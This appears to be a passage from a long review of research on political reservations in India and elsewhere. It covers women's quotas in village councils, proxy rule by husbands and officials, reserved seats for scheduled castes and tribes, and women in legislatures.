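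Even in West Bengal, the evidence is mixed. In *Impact of Political Reservations in West Bengal Local Governments on Anti-Poverty Targeting*, Bardhan, Mookherjee and Parra Torrado (2010) used households' reports of the benefits they received between 1998 and 2004. Where a woman held a reserved presidency, benefits within the village were significantly less well targeted at scheduled castes and tribes, and no better targeted at households headed by women. Bardhan and colleagues suggest that local politicians had been trading benefits for votes, and that inexperienced women were less able to continue this trade. These findings are compatible with Chattopadhyay and Duflo's result, because a village can gain wells while its poorest households lose benefits. But they mean that "women's priorities" may not include those of the poorest women.

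Some studies are more favourable. Green and colleagues report that Cassan and Vandewalle (2021), using a 2005 national survey of rural adults, found that women presidents were much more likely than men to act on women's preferences. In *Women's political leadership and economic empowerment*, Deininger, Nagarajan and Singh (2020) used data from 163 villages in 12 states to study India's national employment guarantee, which promises 100 days of paid work a year to people willing to do unskilled labour on local public works. More villagers appear to have obtained the job cards needed for this work after a reservation. Green and colleagues also cite an analysis of 242 villages surveyed in 2006, in which reservation reduced the time people spent fetching water.

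Two other studies with nationwide data reached different conclusions about services. *Can Political Reservations Empower Women and Affect Economic Outcomes?* reports that reservation affected the delivery of public goods, women's working time and their say over household finances. *Can Political Reservation Improve Female Empowerment?* found little effect on how villagers rated their services, but a clear increase in political participation that outlasted the reservation.

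Bose and Das (2018) come closest to a large-scale confirmation. Using administrative records from nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, they found that reservation increased water projects under the employment guarantee but had little effect on many other kinds of project.

### Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh after 2010

In a working paper, Green and colleagues linked Rajasthan's 2005 and 2010 lotteries to official records for 4,351 councils, more than all earlier studies combined. Their main outcome is the number of projects completed under the employment guarantee from 2011 to 2014. Presidents elected in 2010 were in office during those years, so the 2010 estimates measure a reservation's immediate effect, while the 2005 estimates measure any effect that lasted after the term ended.

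| Type of project | Average with no reservation in 2005 or 2010 | Effect of 2005 reservation (standard error) | Effect of 2010 reservation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 51.56 | −0.03 (1.88) | −0.86 (1.78) |
| Rural roads | 7.93 | −0.23 (0.27) | +0.41 (0.25) |
| Sanitation | 17.77 | +0.29 (1.43) | −0.87 (1.36) |
| Water conservation | 5.76 | −0.05 (0.27) | +0.05 (0.25) |
| Traditional water bodies | 2.69 | +0.11 (0.14) | 0.00 (0.13) |

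None of these effects is statistically significant, and most of the estimates are precise enough to be informative. For the 2010 reservations, the 95% interval for all projects runs from about 8% fewer to 5% more, and an effect on water conservation much larger than 9% in either direction is unlikely. Spending and unfinished projects showed no consistent effect either. Chattopadhyay and Duflo had found 56% more drinking-water facilities in Udaipur's reserved councils, but drinking water is a different category from water conservation and the upkeep of traditional water bodies. Green and colleagues included rural drinking-water projects and, for 2019, piped-water connections in a longer list of outcomes, and very few results on that list were significant.

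They also looked for effects on village life, mostly in a 2019 survey of schools, clinics and children's health. Their main tables on this contain 40 estimates for 20 outcomes, and about 2 of the estimates would be statistically significant by chance alone. The estimate most clearly different from zero is for scholarships for children from scheduled castes, scheduled tribes and other disadvantaged groups. Councils reserved in 2010 had 48 fewer recipients, while councils with no reservation in either year averaged 210. That resembles what Bardhan and colleagues found in West Bengal, but one such result among 40 is weak evidence.

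One five-year term may be too short for a woman to change much, so Green and colleagues compared councils reserved at all four elections from 2005 to 2020 with councils reserved at none. From 2011 to 2023, the councils with four reservations completed about 28 more projects, on a base of 232, with no significant effect on roads or water. But only 143 councils fell into either group, and the standard error was 44. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a half, so the comparison provides very little evidence about long exposure. Officials also stopped assigning reservations purely by lottery after 2010.

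The researchers also rebuilt Bose and Das's data for Uttar Pradesh from the original records and found little sign of the reported effects in the same districts. Across all 21,627 councils in their data for the state, the 2005 and 2010 reservations reduced the number of completed projects by 0.45 and 0.05, from a base of 47. Road projects rose by about a third of a project after each reservation, from a base of 16. This 2% increase is statistically significant in a sample this large but would make little difference to a village.

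### Why the results conflict

Chance may have inflated the first estimates. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the Birbhum study could reliably detect an increase of about 11 water facilities per village, but it found an increase of only 9. When a study with so little statistical power finds an effect, it tends to overestimate its size. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. Chattopadhyay and Duflo collected the Udaipur data after writing a first draft about Birbhum. Water provision rose again, and roads moved the opposite way, as expected from the requests there. Small samples also weaken the contrary evidence, since a survey of 32 or 80 councils could easily miss a real effect.

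The two districts may also have been unusual. Birbhum had a reputation for well-run councils, and the Udaipur hamlets were in villages where a local charity was active. A woman president may find it easier to carry out her plans in such places.

Timing is another possible explanation. Around 2000 a woman president was a novelty, but by 2011 male politicians had had years to adapt. Green and colleagues suggest that some men may have learned to put female relatives into reserved seats. Others may have begun to build what women wanted because they expected to face women as rivals, which would hide the system's benefits in this comparison. However, this explanation does not fit all the studies, since the southern survey that found no effect dates from 2002 and the national surveys with favourable results from 2005 and 2006.

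The source of the data does not settle why the findings differ either. The surveys disagree with one another, and so do the two analyses of official records from Uttar Pradesh. Both sources can also be unreliable, since villagers' answers may depend on what they think of having a woman in charge, and middlemen can falsify official records. The differences may depend more on what each study counted. Chattopadhyay and Duflo counted repairs as well as new facilities, so their total included mended hand pumps, which might never appear among the completed projects of an employment programme.

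The rules on spending support the same conclusion. The employment guarantee exists to provide work, and materials may account for no more than 40% of a project's cost, which suits digging ponds and building earth roads better than installing pumps. A woman president who wanted drinking water might have paid for it from another fund and left the employment projects unchanged. Green and colleagues reply that presidents propose the projects and choose the suppliers, and that similar councils use the programme very differently, so presidents seem to have some choice. Their evidence is therefore strong that reservation did not change these public works in general. It is weaker on drinking water, the good that Chattopadhyay and Duflo found had increased in both districts. Council accounts covering every source of money would be a better test.

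Elections could also have led female and male presidents to act more alike. A woman who hopes to be re-elected needs men's votes, and Green and colleagues note that men usually cast more than half of the votes in council elections. Rajasthan may have strengthened this incentive by reserving half of presidencies from 2010, which gave a sitting woman a better chance of standing again in a reserved seat.

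Finally, many of the women may not have been governing. When Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood had callers telephone presidents elected in Rajasthan in 2020, only 9% of calls to those in reserved seats reached the woman herself. If a husband runs the council, his wife's preferences have almost no influence on its decisions, and reservation should change little. But not all women presidents are proxies. *Are husbands the problem?*, an article in the Indian magazine *Seminar*, reports that 66% of women presidents interviewed in Maharashtra said they made most of the council decisions in their household, compared with 87% of men. In Birbhum, 43% of the women in reserved seats told Chattopadhyay and Duflo that their husbands helped them with the job, yet reserved councils there still provided more water.

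## Who quotas bring in, what power they get and how others react

Two European studies found that quotas led to more able politicians. Opponents often predict that parties and villages obliged to choose women will end up with less able ones. If they are right, women in reserved seats might change little because they lack the skills for the job. The evidence from India is less encouraging, though researchers disagree about it, partly because they compare women presidents with different groups of people.

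### A Swedish quota that improved the men

In 1993 Sweden's Social Democratic Party told its 290 local branches to alternate women and men on their lists of council candidates. Seats go to candidates roughly in list order, so some men lost places that would have got them elected. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) studied how the rule affected the competence of the party's councillors.

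Besley and colleagues measured competence by comparing each politician's income with the incomes of people of the same sex and similar age and education who worked in the same sector, allowing for differences between municipalities. Income alone would have ranked almost any banker above almost any nurse. They classed as competent those who did better on this comparison than the median councillor in their party.

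The measure seems to capture something relevant to politics. Politicians classed as competent were about 9 percentage points more likely than others to win re-election, and the men among them had scored somewhat higher on the army's tests of reasoning and leadership at 18. But the measure leaves out skills that employers don't pay for. And because it compares women's incomes with those of other women, it can't show whether the women were as able as the men.

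The rule changed some branches far more than others. Between the 1991 and 1994 elections, women's share of a branch's seats rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but by as much as 30 in some places. For every 10-point rise in women's share, the share of men who were competent rose by 4.4 points when Besley and colleagues allowed for each municipality's own trend, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The share of women who were competent did not change significantly, but that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 5.

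Besley and colleagues found that a quota for women made male politicians more competent, because it pushed out mediocre male leaders and their more competent successors chose more competent candidates. Local leaders largely decide who goes on the party's list. An able colleague wins votes for the party but may also take the leader's job, so a mediocre leader has a reason to choose mediocre candidates. The model does not guarantee that a quota will bring improvement, because a mediocre leader could also protect himself by picking mediocre women. The improvement was statistically significant for three elections but had disappeared by 2014.

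Italy had a weaker quota from March 1993 until September 1995, when the Constitutional Court struck it down. Neither sex could fill more than two-thirds of the places on a list of council candidates, or three-quarters in smaller municipalities. In *Gender quotas and the quality of politicians*, Baltrunaite, Bello and colleagues (2014) compared more than 7,600 municipalities that voted in this period with 424 that did not. Councillors' average schooling rose by 0.12 to 0.24 years (six weeks to three months) more where the quota had applied. Women councillors had more schooling than men on average, and fewer men with little schooling won seats.

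The municipalities not subject to the Italian quota were more often in the south and had lower employment, so trends in schooling might have differed there regardless of the quota. Years of schooling are also a cruder measure than relative earnings because they leave out what people learned at work. A council with more graduates may also resemble its voters less.

Neither result applies easily to an Indian village. A party that must include women on a long candidate list can drop its weakest men. But a village has only one president, so reserving that post for a woman excludes the man who would otherwise have won it, however able he is.

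### Less schooling, but compared with whom?

Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood used candidates' sworn declarations to compare village presidents elected to reserved and open seats in Rajasthan in 2020. Among winners of reserved seats, 12% were graduates, compared with 24% in open seats, and their typical wealth was about 30% lower. They were also more likely to describe themselves as unemployed (61% compared with 10%), although men without a formal job may be less willing to do so. The gaps were nearly the same among all candidates, so they reflect who stood for office more than whom voters preferred.

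Other studies seem to contradict each other on the quality of women presidents. *Tokenism or Agency?* (Ban and Rao, 2008) found that women presidents in southern India came from the upper end of the quality distribution of women. It found no support for the claim that elites install poorly educated, elderly women as tokens. *Does Female Reservation Affect Long-Term Political Outcomes?* (Deininger, Jin and colleagues, 2015) used national data covering 15 years and found that the quality of leaders declined under reservation.

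Both findings can be true. Suppose the average woman in a village has three years of schooling, the woman president has six and the man she replaced had eight. She has far more schooling than the average woman, but reservation has still lowered the president's schooling by two years. Comparing her with other women is the right way to judge whether elites deliberately picked someone weak, while comparing her with the previous president shows what qualifications the village lost.

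Qualifications are only an indirect sign of how well someone will govern. Ban and Rao found that women presidents performed no differently from men overall, and better than men where the women had more political experience and upper castes were less dominant. In Tamil Nadu, women in reserved seats had about as much education as other presidents but knew less about the job and had less contact with higher officials, according to Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood's summary of Gajwani and Zhang.

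The national data suggest that leaders' weaker qualifications may have done harm. An earlier version of the 2015 study, *Does female reservation affect long-term political outcomes?*, reports that reservation often made services worse. A related 2012 paper, *Can Political Reservation Improve Female Empowerment?*, found a small effect on services and attributes it to the leaders' weaker qualifications and limited control over budgets. Both papers also report that women's political participation rose, which could eventually make up for a less experienced president.

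A quota for women can also change which castes hold office. In *Do Gender Quotas Hurt Less Privileged Groups?* (2020), Karekurve-Ramachandra and Lee found that reserving city council seats in Delhi for women reduced the number held by the Other Backward Classes, a large group of disadvantaged castes, and increased the number held by upper castes. This can't happen when a village presidency reserved for women is also reserved for a particular caste group, because only women from that group may stand.

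### Who answers the president's phone

In 2024, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood had callers ring about 1,000 presidents in Rajasthan, half of them in seats reserved for women, using the phone numbers candidates give in their sworn declarations. Someone answered 377 of the calls to reserved seats. Of those, 9% reached the president herself and 85% reached a male relative, most often her husband. In open seats, 76% of answered calls reached the president.

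When callers asked to speak to the woman president, the person who answered usually refused, and handed over the phone only 3 times in 331. Some men explained that they were the "sarpanch pati", the president's husband, and dealt with council matters. Women in open seats were hardly easier to reach. Of the 32 whose phone was answered, only 5 took the call themselves, while male relatives took 26. The problem therefore doesn't seem limited to reserved seats, although reservation creates many more such cases.

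Some of the gap may have nothing to do with power. In rural India, 57% of women aged 15 to 49 own a mobile phone, compared with 81% of men. But if that difference were the only reason women presidents were harder to reach than men, callers would have reached more than half of them. The researchers also could not rule out that women are warier of unknown numbers. In the city of Jaipur, callers reached women in reserved seats on 32% of calls.

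A relative who answers the phone may be helping the president rather than replacing her. Huidobro, Prillaman and Singhania (2025), in *Family Politics*, collected data from more than 6,000 officials, relatives and citizens in the Indian states of Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh. They found that families share the work of governing whether the president is a man or a woman, but that female presidents have significantly less authority than male ones. *Men co-opt women's political authority in gender quota elections*, the Clayman Institute's account of the research, reports that almost all male presidents said they had the final say, compared with 40% of women.

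Besides questioning presidents, the researchers went into villages and asked people to help them find the person in charge. In many villages where a woman held a reserved seat, people sent them to one of her male relatives.

Many of these women had run for office expecting to govern. They rated their own abilities highly and felt cheated when relatives with more money and education took over. According to the Clayman Institute, some families educate one woman so that she can win the seat for her husband or father-in-law. Voters and researchers might take her schooling as a sign that she is an independent leader.

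### Officials as well as husbands

For *Who Actually Governs?*, Heinze, Brulé and Chauchard (2025) surveyed 320 village councils in Maharashtra in 2020 and 2021. A lottery there reserves half of the council presidencies for women. In each village, they interviewed the president, six well-informed residents and the council secretary, a state official who administers the council. They also brought the president, vice president and secretary together to discuss village business and make a joint decision. The study therefore has reputational measures of influence, based on who people said mattered, and behavioural ones, based on who spoke and shaped the decision.

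Presidents in reserved seats were less central than presidents in open seats on all eight measures, by 10 to 27 percentage points. Women held 22.5% of the open seats, and adjusting for this, as in the earlier wells example, raises the gap to between 13 and 35 points.

Heinze and colleagues offer two explanations, selection and discrimination. Women in reserved seats were younger, less educated, less experienced and less well connected, and might have had less influence for those reasons. Alternatively, their colleagues may discriminate against them, either because they assume that any woman in a reserved seat is inexperienced or because they dislike taking direction from a woman, however experienced she is.

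The evidence for selection is clearer than the evidence for discrimination. Heinze and colleagues base the case for discrimination on interviews in one district, where about a fifth of vice presidents and secretaries said openly that women make worse leaders. About half of the vice presidents thought it socially acceptable for someone else to do the president's work, and 85% of secretaries thought higher officials were unlikely to punish it. These answers make discrimination plausible, but they can't show how much of the gap it causes. To measure that, researchers would need to compare women and men with the same experience and connections.

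The same researchers later extended the survey to 604 councils. *Inclusive reforms as levers for social exclusion* (Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze, 2025) reports who dominated the group discussion.

| Person | Most influential, open seats | Most influential, reserved seats | Share of talk, open seats | Share of talk, reserved seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 36% | 10% | 34% | 21% |
| Vice president | 14% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
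| Secretary | 40% | 57% | 41% | 46% |
| President's spouse | 0.3% | 4% | 0.7% | 4% |

The secretary held most of the influence that women presidents lacked. Even in open seats, where most presidents are men, the secretary was slightly more likely than the president to dominate. In an article for *Seminar*, the three researchers therefore argue that the public debate blames husbands too much. Council rules are vague about who should speak and who decides, so experienced officials and landowners can push newcomers aside. One woman told Heinze that she had never seen the council's chequebook, although the law made her jointly responsible for it.

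The discussions are weak evidence about husbands, however, because the researchers designed them so that husbands would almost always be absent, and a husband who decides everything at home has no need to attend. Their interviews are more informative. Secretaries said that 62% of women presidents worked completely independently of their relatives, compared with 95% of men. Almost a quarter of women presidents said they were not the main decision-maker on the council. Of these, 12% named their husband instead, 33% the secretary and 35% another council member. A woman may find it easier to complain to an interviewer about an official than about her husband, but the answers agree with the pattern in the discussions.

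These figures are hard to reconcile with the 9% of women who answered their phones in Rajasthan. The states may differ, as Maharashtra has a longer history of women's activism. The two measures could also give different results in the same state, because a woman who makes most of the decisions may leave her phone to her husband, and one who makes few may not admit it. Neither state's figures are a good estimate of the share of proxies in India as a whole.

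Council members sometimes cut a woman's time in office short. In parts of Maharashtra, councillors choose the president, and in about 40% of 163 villages with this system they had forced a president to resign early so that someone else could have a turn. This happened to fewer than 5% of upper-caste male presidents but to more than 55% of presidents who were Dalit women, from castes once treated as untouchable. A president who must leave after a year or so has little time to learn the job, and whoever arranged the rotation gains influence.

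*Democratic Deepening or Elite Persistence?* (Heinze, 2025) tests whether the method of election matters in Maharashtra, which let villagers elect presidents directly from 2017 and returned the choice to councillors in 2020. Directly elected presidents had more real authority, but more of them came from the traditional elite. Local bosses who could no longer easily place a proxy in office had begun to run themselves. The method of election predicted interference by outsiders better than gender quotas did, which suggests that proxies are a wider problem in village politics, of which control over women in reserved seats is a particularly common form.

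Which remedy might work depends on who holds the power. In 2020 Rajasthan ordered officials to remove a woman president if her husband did her job, but this does nothing about a domineering secretary. An experiment reported in *Seminar* instead asked every council member to state a preference during a discussion. This had raised presidents' influence over decisions by at least 30%, though the experiment was still under way when the article was written.

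### How men and families respond

Women who do exercise power may meet resistance from the people they govern. In experiments that Gangadharan and colleagues (2016) ran in Bihar villages, men contributed less to a shared fund when a woman led the group. *Women's Political Representation and Intimate Partner Violence* (Anukriti, Erten and Mukherjee, 2022) cites this as evidence that men punish women leaders for breaking social norms. A woman president who depends on villagers' cooperation could therefore achieve less than an equally capable man.

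Indian law reforms gave daughters the same right as sons to inherit family property, but a daughter often needs a local official's help to claim it. In *Women, Power, and Property* (2020), Brulé found that women presidents of village councils helped enforce these rights and that families resisted. Resistance was strongest when a daughter had already married, because she could no longer offer to give up her dowry in exchange for a share of the land.

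Anukriti and colleagues studied a more serious response, violence by husbands. They looked at women elected to India's state legislatures, which had no quota for women. Their data came from a 2015–16 national survey, and 22% of the married women in their sample reported physical abuse by their husbands in the past year. They used a close-election design, comparing races that a woman won by less than 3 percentage points with races that a man won by less than that margin.

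Rural women scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on an index of physical abuse in districts where women's share of seats was 13 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. There was no clear effect in towns. The estimate depends on few contests, since on average only 3% of a district's constituencies had a close race between a woman and a man. Marshall's objection to using close elections as evidence also applies, because the women who narrowly won may have differed from the men in more than their sex.

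The increase could also reflect greater willingness to report abuse. Anukriti and colleagues can't rule this out, but women's attitudes to violence did not change. Neither did their reports of psychological abuse, which depend more on how a woman interprets her husband's behaviour.

They think contraception is the most likely explanation. Districts with more women legislators had better access to health facilities and more female health workers, and rural women there used more modern contraception and waited longer between births. The rise in violence was concentrated among couples in which the husband wanted sons more strongly than his wife did. If this explanation is right, some husbands were reacting to women's greater access to contraception and use of it, whether or not those husbands cared who sat in the legislature.

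## Seats reserved for castes and tribes in India

India began reserving seats for disadvantaged castes and tribes in 1950, about four decades before it did so for women. The scheduled castes, about 16% of the population, come from groups that the caste system confined to work such as skinning dead animals and removing human waste. The scheduled tribes, about 8%, have mostly lived in isolated areas and depended on traditional farming. According to *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?* (Pande 2002), the poverty rate in the two groups was roughly one and a half times that among other Indians.

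India reserves seats in each state assembly for the scheduled castes and scheduled tribes in proportion to each group's share of the state's population. Very few members of either group would win seats without this reservation. In 1967, scheduled caste politicians held 4 of the 2,723 unreserved seats in state assemblies, and scheduled tribe politicians held 8.

### Who may stand and who votes

In a constituency reserved for the scheduled castes, only members of those castes may stand for election, but every adult may vote. This arrangement came from a dispute between B. R. Ambedkar, who led a movement of the castes then called untouchable, and Mohandas Gandhi. According to Ideas for India's *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes*, Ambedkar wanted separate electorates, in which only untouchable voters would fill the reserved seats, so that the winners would answer to their own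 group. Gandhi thought this would cut those voters off from other Hindus. Under the Poona Pact of 1932, Ambedkar got the reserved seats but gave up the separate electorates.

The scheduled castes are a minority in every constituency, including the reserved ones. Owens, Upward and Vinod (2026), in *From quotas to classrooms*, give the example of Ropar, a district in Punjab. The constituency reserved there after the 1971 census had the district's highest share of scheduled castes, at only 29%. Suppose 100 people vote, 29 of them from the scheduled castes, and both candidates are from the scheduled castes, as the rule requires. One candidate promises new wells in the scheduled castes' hamlet and the other promises them in the main village. If everyone votes for the nearer wells, the first candidate loses 71 to 29. The winner therefore has good reason not to favour the scheduled castes, despite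 belonging to them.

Scheduled tribes are more geographically concentrated than scheduled castes. They form a majority in about half of the constituencies reserved for them, so their representatives more often need the votes of tribal voters.

In Pande's model, reserved seats do not change policy if parties can bind their candidates to a programme, because the winner's caste is then irrelevant, as in Downs's model. If parties can't, low-caste legislators will seek transfers to their own group, but they will get them only if the assembly gives each bloc some influence in proportion to its size. Under strict majority rule, the other legislators outvote them. Reservation can even help the opponents of redistribution, because poor high-caste voters may switch to the party of the rich if reservation makes the party of the poor likely to favour low castes.

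Indian commentators disagreed about whether these conditions held. Some thought that party committees and upper-caste voters constrained legislators in reserved seats. Others pointed to times when these legislators had acted together. In the national parliament of 1967–72, for example, they voted as a bloc and defeated the governing Congress party on an amendment about safeguards for castes and tribes.

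### Government jobs for castes, welfare spending for tribes

A state might spend more on a growing group because there are more people to serve or more votes to win, regardless of who sits in the assembly. Pande separated this effect from that of reserved seats by using the delay between a change in population and a change in seats. A national commission revises the reserved seats only after a new census, and the revision takes effect only at a state's next election. Suppose a census shows the scheduled castes growing from 14% to 16% of the population in two states, and one votes the following year and the other three years later. Until the second state votes, both have the same larger share of scheduled castes, but only the first has the extra legislators. If its policy also changes first, the extra legislators are the likely reason.

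Pande applied this reasoning to 16 large states from 1960 to 1992. Duflo reports the results from the version of Pande's paper published in 2003. When the scheduled castes' share of seats rose by 1 percentage point, the share of state government jobs set aside for disadvantaged groups rose by about 0.6 points. When the tribes' share of seats rose by 1 point, the share of state spending that went to tribal welfare programmes rose by 0.8 points, a large effect given that the average state spent 3 to 4% of its budget on such programmes. But seats for castes had no clear effect on caste welfare programmes, and seats for tribes had no clear effect on job quotas.

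Pande argues that each group's legislators sought the policies their group could best use. The scheduled castes are better educated than the tribes and live scattered across each state, so they are well served by job quotas, which a person can use anywhere. Tribes gain more from housing schemes and other projects tied to a place.

The money for these gains may have come from other services. In Pande's working paper, total spending did not change, but education's share of it fell by almost 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of seats held by either group. *The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities* (Chin and Prakash, 2010) reports that in the published version of Pande's paper, tribal seats reduced both education spending and total spending. Tribal families might therefore have gained housing but had fewer teachers, and Pande warned against concluding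 that reservation had made people better off overall.

Chin and Prakash extended the data to 2000 and looked at poverty. They found that an extra percentage point of seats for tribes lowered a state's poverty rate by 1.1 points, and by 1.2 points in the countryside, where over 90% of tribal people live. Seats for the scheduled castes had no significant effect.

The estimate for tribes is surprisingly large. Tribes make up 8.6% of India's population, so if everyone who escaped poverty was tribal, reserving one more percentage point of seats for tribes would have lifted about one tribal person in eight above the poverty line. Chin and Prakash infer that poor people outside the tribes probably gained too, based on a similar calculation for towns. The estimate may also be too high. The government stopped revising the reserved seats after applying the 1971 census, so the study relies on a few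 rounds of changes in 16 states.

The different result for the scheduled castes is easier to understand. A reserved government job usually goes to someone with some schooling, who may not have been poor. Chin and Prakash also found that seats for the scheduled castes reduced poverty less in states where the population was divided into more castes, perhaps because legislators there disagreed about who should benefit. They found no sign that a group's geographic isolation made its seats more effective, but they measured isolation by district, and districts may be too large to show how segregated villages are.

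### No visible gain in reserved constituencies

Pande's results come from whole states. Jensenius looked for effects inside the reserved constituencies in *Development from representation?* (2015), using data on more than 3,100 constituencies in 15 states. The same seats stayed reserved from 1974 to 2007, so some places had representatives from the scheduled castes for decades while their neighbours had almost none. Jensenius paired each reserved constituency with an unreserved one that had a similar share of scheduled castes, and compared their development from 1971 to 2001.

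Jensenius found no detectable difference between reserved and other constituencies in village amenities, literacy or employment, either for the scheduled castes or for other residents. In more than 100 interviews with politicians, officials, activists and voters, Jensenius heard reasons for this much like those Ambedkar had feared. Some legislators wanted to do more for their own group, but they needed their party to renominate them and other castes to vote for them. The result also counts against the common complaint that politicians from reserved seats are ineffective, since their constituencies did not fall behind.

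Owens and colleagues checked this result with a different method. Within each district, officials reserve the constituencies with the highest share of scheduled castes, so the researchers compared constituencies just above the cut-off with those just below it. They found no significant differences in 2001 or in 2011, by which time most states had given legislators their own funds for local projects. But the estimates for village electricity and roads are imprecise and do not rule out sizeable effects.

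The same researchers did find an effect on schooling. A national law that took effect in 2010 required private schools to give a quarter of their places free to poor children and disadvantaged groups, but many schools ignored it. In constituencies reserved after the boundaries changed in 2008, more children from the scheduled castes went to private primary schools. The increase is given as 0.8 percentage points in the paper's introduction and 2.1 in its results, so its size is unclear. Caste is not the only possible reason for the increase, because the reserved seats were also about 8 percentage points more likely to be held by a woman. But there was no increase among tribal children, which suggests that caste played a part. Pressing schools to obey a national law is also less politically risky for a legislator than moving a road project away from other voters.

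### Caste and party in village councils

Council presidents have more direct control over who gets what. The constitution also reserves some of their posts for scheduled castes and tribes, and early studies found that this helped those groups. Duflo reports that where a member of either group held a reserved post, households from these groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to have received a toilet, an electricity connection or a private water connection from a government scheme. In another survey, scheduled-caste hamlets received an 11% larger share of a village's public works when the presidency was reserved for scheduled castes.

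In *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, Dunning and Nilekani (2013) found that reserving council presidencies for castes and tribes had only weak effects on whether those groups received benefits. They used a natural experiment in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar, and surveyed voters, council members, presidents and officials. They also ran survey experiments to compare how much a politician's party and caste influenced people's votes and the benefits they expected. They concluded that party ties between castes can weaken a quota's effect.

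Suppose a village has 100 households, 20 of them from the scheduled castes, and two parties each have the support of half the households in every caste. A president from the scheduled castes who gives 50 work placements to their own party's supporters will give 10 to scheduled-caste households and 40 to others. A president of another caste would do the same, so the scheduled castes get their 20% share either way. Even a president who is fully in charge and cares about caste may favour the party's supporters, because they are the people who can secure another nomination.

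EGAP's research summary, *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, cautions that the study measures the quotas' effects over one election cycle, not all their effects since they began. Like the comparison of reserved and open councils for women, the study can't detect changes that reservation has brought to all villages.

### Permanent quotas in the Scheduled Areas

Parts of nine Indian states belong to the Scheduled Areas, which the government set apart to protect tribal populations. A 1996 law reserved every presidency and at least half of the seats on all three tiers of local councils there for tribal politicians. The quotas took effect at the next local elections, held as early as 2000 in Rajasthan and as late as 2010 in Jharkhand. Reserved presidencies are permanent in the Scheduled Areas but rotate between villages elsewhere.

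*Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2020) compares villages on either side of the boundary. Its main estimates use 32,641 villages within 10 km of it. The two sides were similar but not identical before the quotas, and the researchers adjusted for the differences. They used official records to measure how many days of work each group received under the national employment guarantee in 2012–13.

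| Group | Average days of work per council outside the Scheduled Areas | Difference inside the Scheduled Areas | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes | 4,307 | +24.1% | 4.6 points |
| Scheduled castes | 1,260 | no clear difference | 5.3 points |
| Everyone else | 4,182 | −12.5% | 4.5 points |
| All groups | 9,748 | no clear difference | 3.5 points |

The scheduled tribes gained about 1,040 days of work per council, mostly work that would otherwise have gone to people in neither disadvantaged group. The total number of days worked did not fall noticeably, and the estimate makes a drop of more than about 8% unlikely. The result for the scheduled castes is less certain because their numbers are small, and the data are consistent with a 10% loss for them.

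Gulzar and colleagues describe the people who lost work as relatively privileged. As a group they are, but the programme offers hard manual work at low pay, which people with better options seldom take. Many of those who lost work were probably poor too.

Villages in the Scheduled Areas were also about 3 percentage points more likely to have a completed road under a national road-building programme than villages outside, where the figure was 13%. Since a road serves everyone in the village, tribal leaders do not seem to have neglected shared services to secure jobs for their group. The quota may not explain all of these gains, though, because the 1996 law was also meant to give tribal communities more control over their own affairs.

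### What the group's share of voters does and doesn't explain

Some of these findings conflict less than they seem to. A job quota covers a whole state, so scheduled-caste graduates benefit equally whether or not their constituency is reserved. Jensenius compared reserved and unreserved constituencies, and would have found no difference even if legislators from reserved seats had won thousands of jobs for their group. Pande's method can detect such a gain but can't show whether a legislator did anything for the people of one constituency.

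Findings also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gulzar and colleagues found that the quota moved a good deal of work from one group to another but left the total days of work unchanged, so they would have found no effect if they had recorded only the total. Jensenius did look at castes separately, but literacy and employment change slowly and depend on much besides a legislator. By contrast, a president can change who is hired for a ditch-digging project within a season.

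Results from the Scheduled Areas complicate the obvious explanation for why tribal seats did more than caste seats at state level, which is that tribes more often make up most of the electorate in their reserved seats. The quota raised tribes' days of work by more than 40% in villages where they were outnumbered, but by only about 6%, which is not statistically significant, where they were already the largest group. Gulzar and colleagues reason that tribes already had influence in villages where they were the largest group, so a quota could add little. Consistent with this, they found gains only where the state assembly seat was not also reserved for a tribe.

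That accounts for the small effect where tribes were strong, but not for the large one where they were weak. We would expect a president who needs other groups' votes to hesitate to shift work from them to tribal households, and Jensenius heard of scheduled-caste politicians who held back for fear of seeming "too SC". One possible reason for the large effect is that in the Scheduled Areas tribal politicians chair all three tiers of local government and hold at least half the council seats, so a president has allies. Another is that the post is permanently reserved, so a president can stand again on a record of helping tribal voters. Where reservation rotates, a president whose seat will be open to all castes next time may depend on a party to find another post. No study has yet varied the size of the group, the number of reserved seats and the rotation rule separately, so the evidence can't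 show which matters most.

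## Women in legislatures: agendas, laws and spending

Women held 27.4% of the world's parliamentary seats in 2025, up from 11% in 1995, according to CEPR's *More women in politics does not always mean more gender equality* (2026). Quotas have contributed to the rise and take three main forms. Candidate quotas legally require every party to include a minimum share of women among its candidates, as in Spanish and Italian local elections. Party quotas are rules that parties adopt for themselves, such as the Swedish Social Democrats' alternating lists. The third form is reserved seats, which India uses in its villages.

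Only reserved seats guarantee that women are elected. If a party expects to win 4 seats with a list of 10 names, and the law requires 4 of the 10 to be women, the party can comply by putting the women in the last four places, where none of them will win a seat. Esteve-Volart and Bagues, as reported by Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca, found a similar pattern in Spain, where party leaders tended to put women in constituencies or list positions where they had little chance of winning.

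Voting rules can also help elect women. In 2013 Italy combined a list quota for local councils with a rule that let voters name two candidates if they were of different sexes. Women's share of council seats rose by 18 percentage points, mostly because women received more of these personal votes.

### One vote among hundreds

A village president who wants a pump has to persuade a small council, while a member of parliament has one vote among hundreds and her party usually tries to influence how she uses it. Suppose a 400-seat parliament passes its budget by 210 votes to 190, with every member following the party line. If a quota replaces 70 of the men with women from the same parties who also follow the party line, the vote is the same. The women can change the budget only by influencing what their parties propose or by voting against them.

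Slegten and Heyndels surveyed Belgian members of parliament and found that women took more left-wing positions than men from the same party on crime, culture and welfare.

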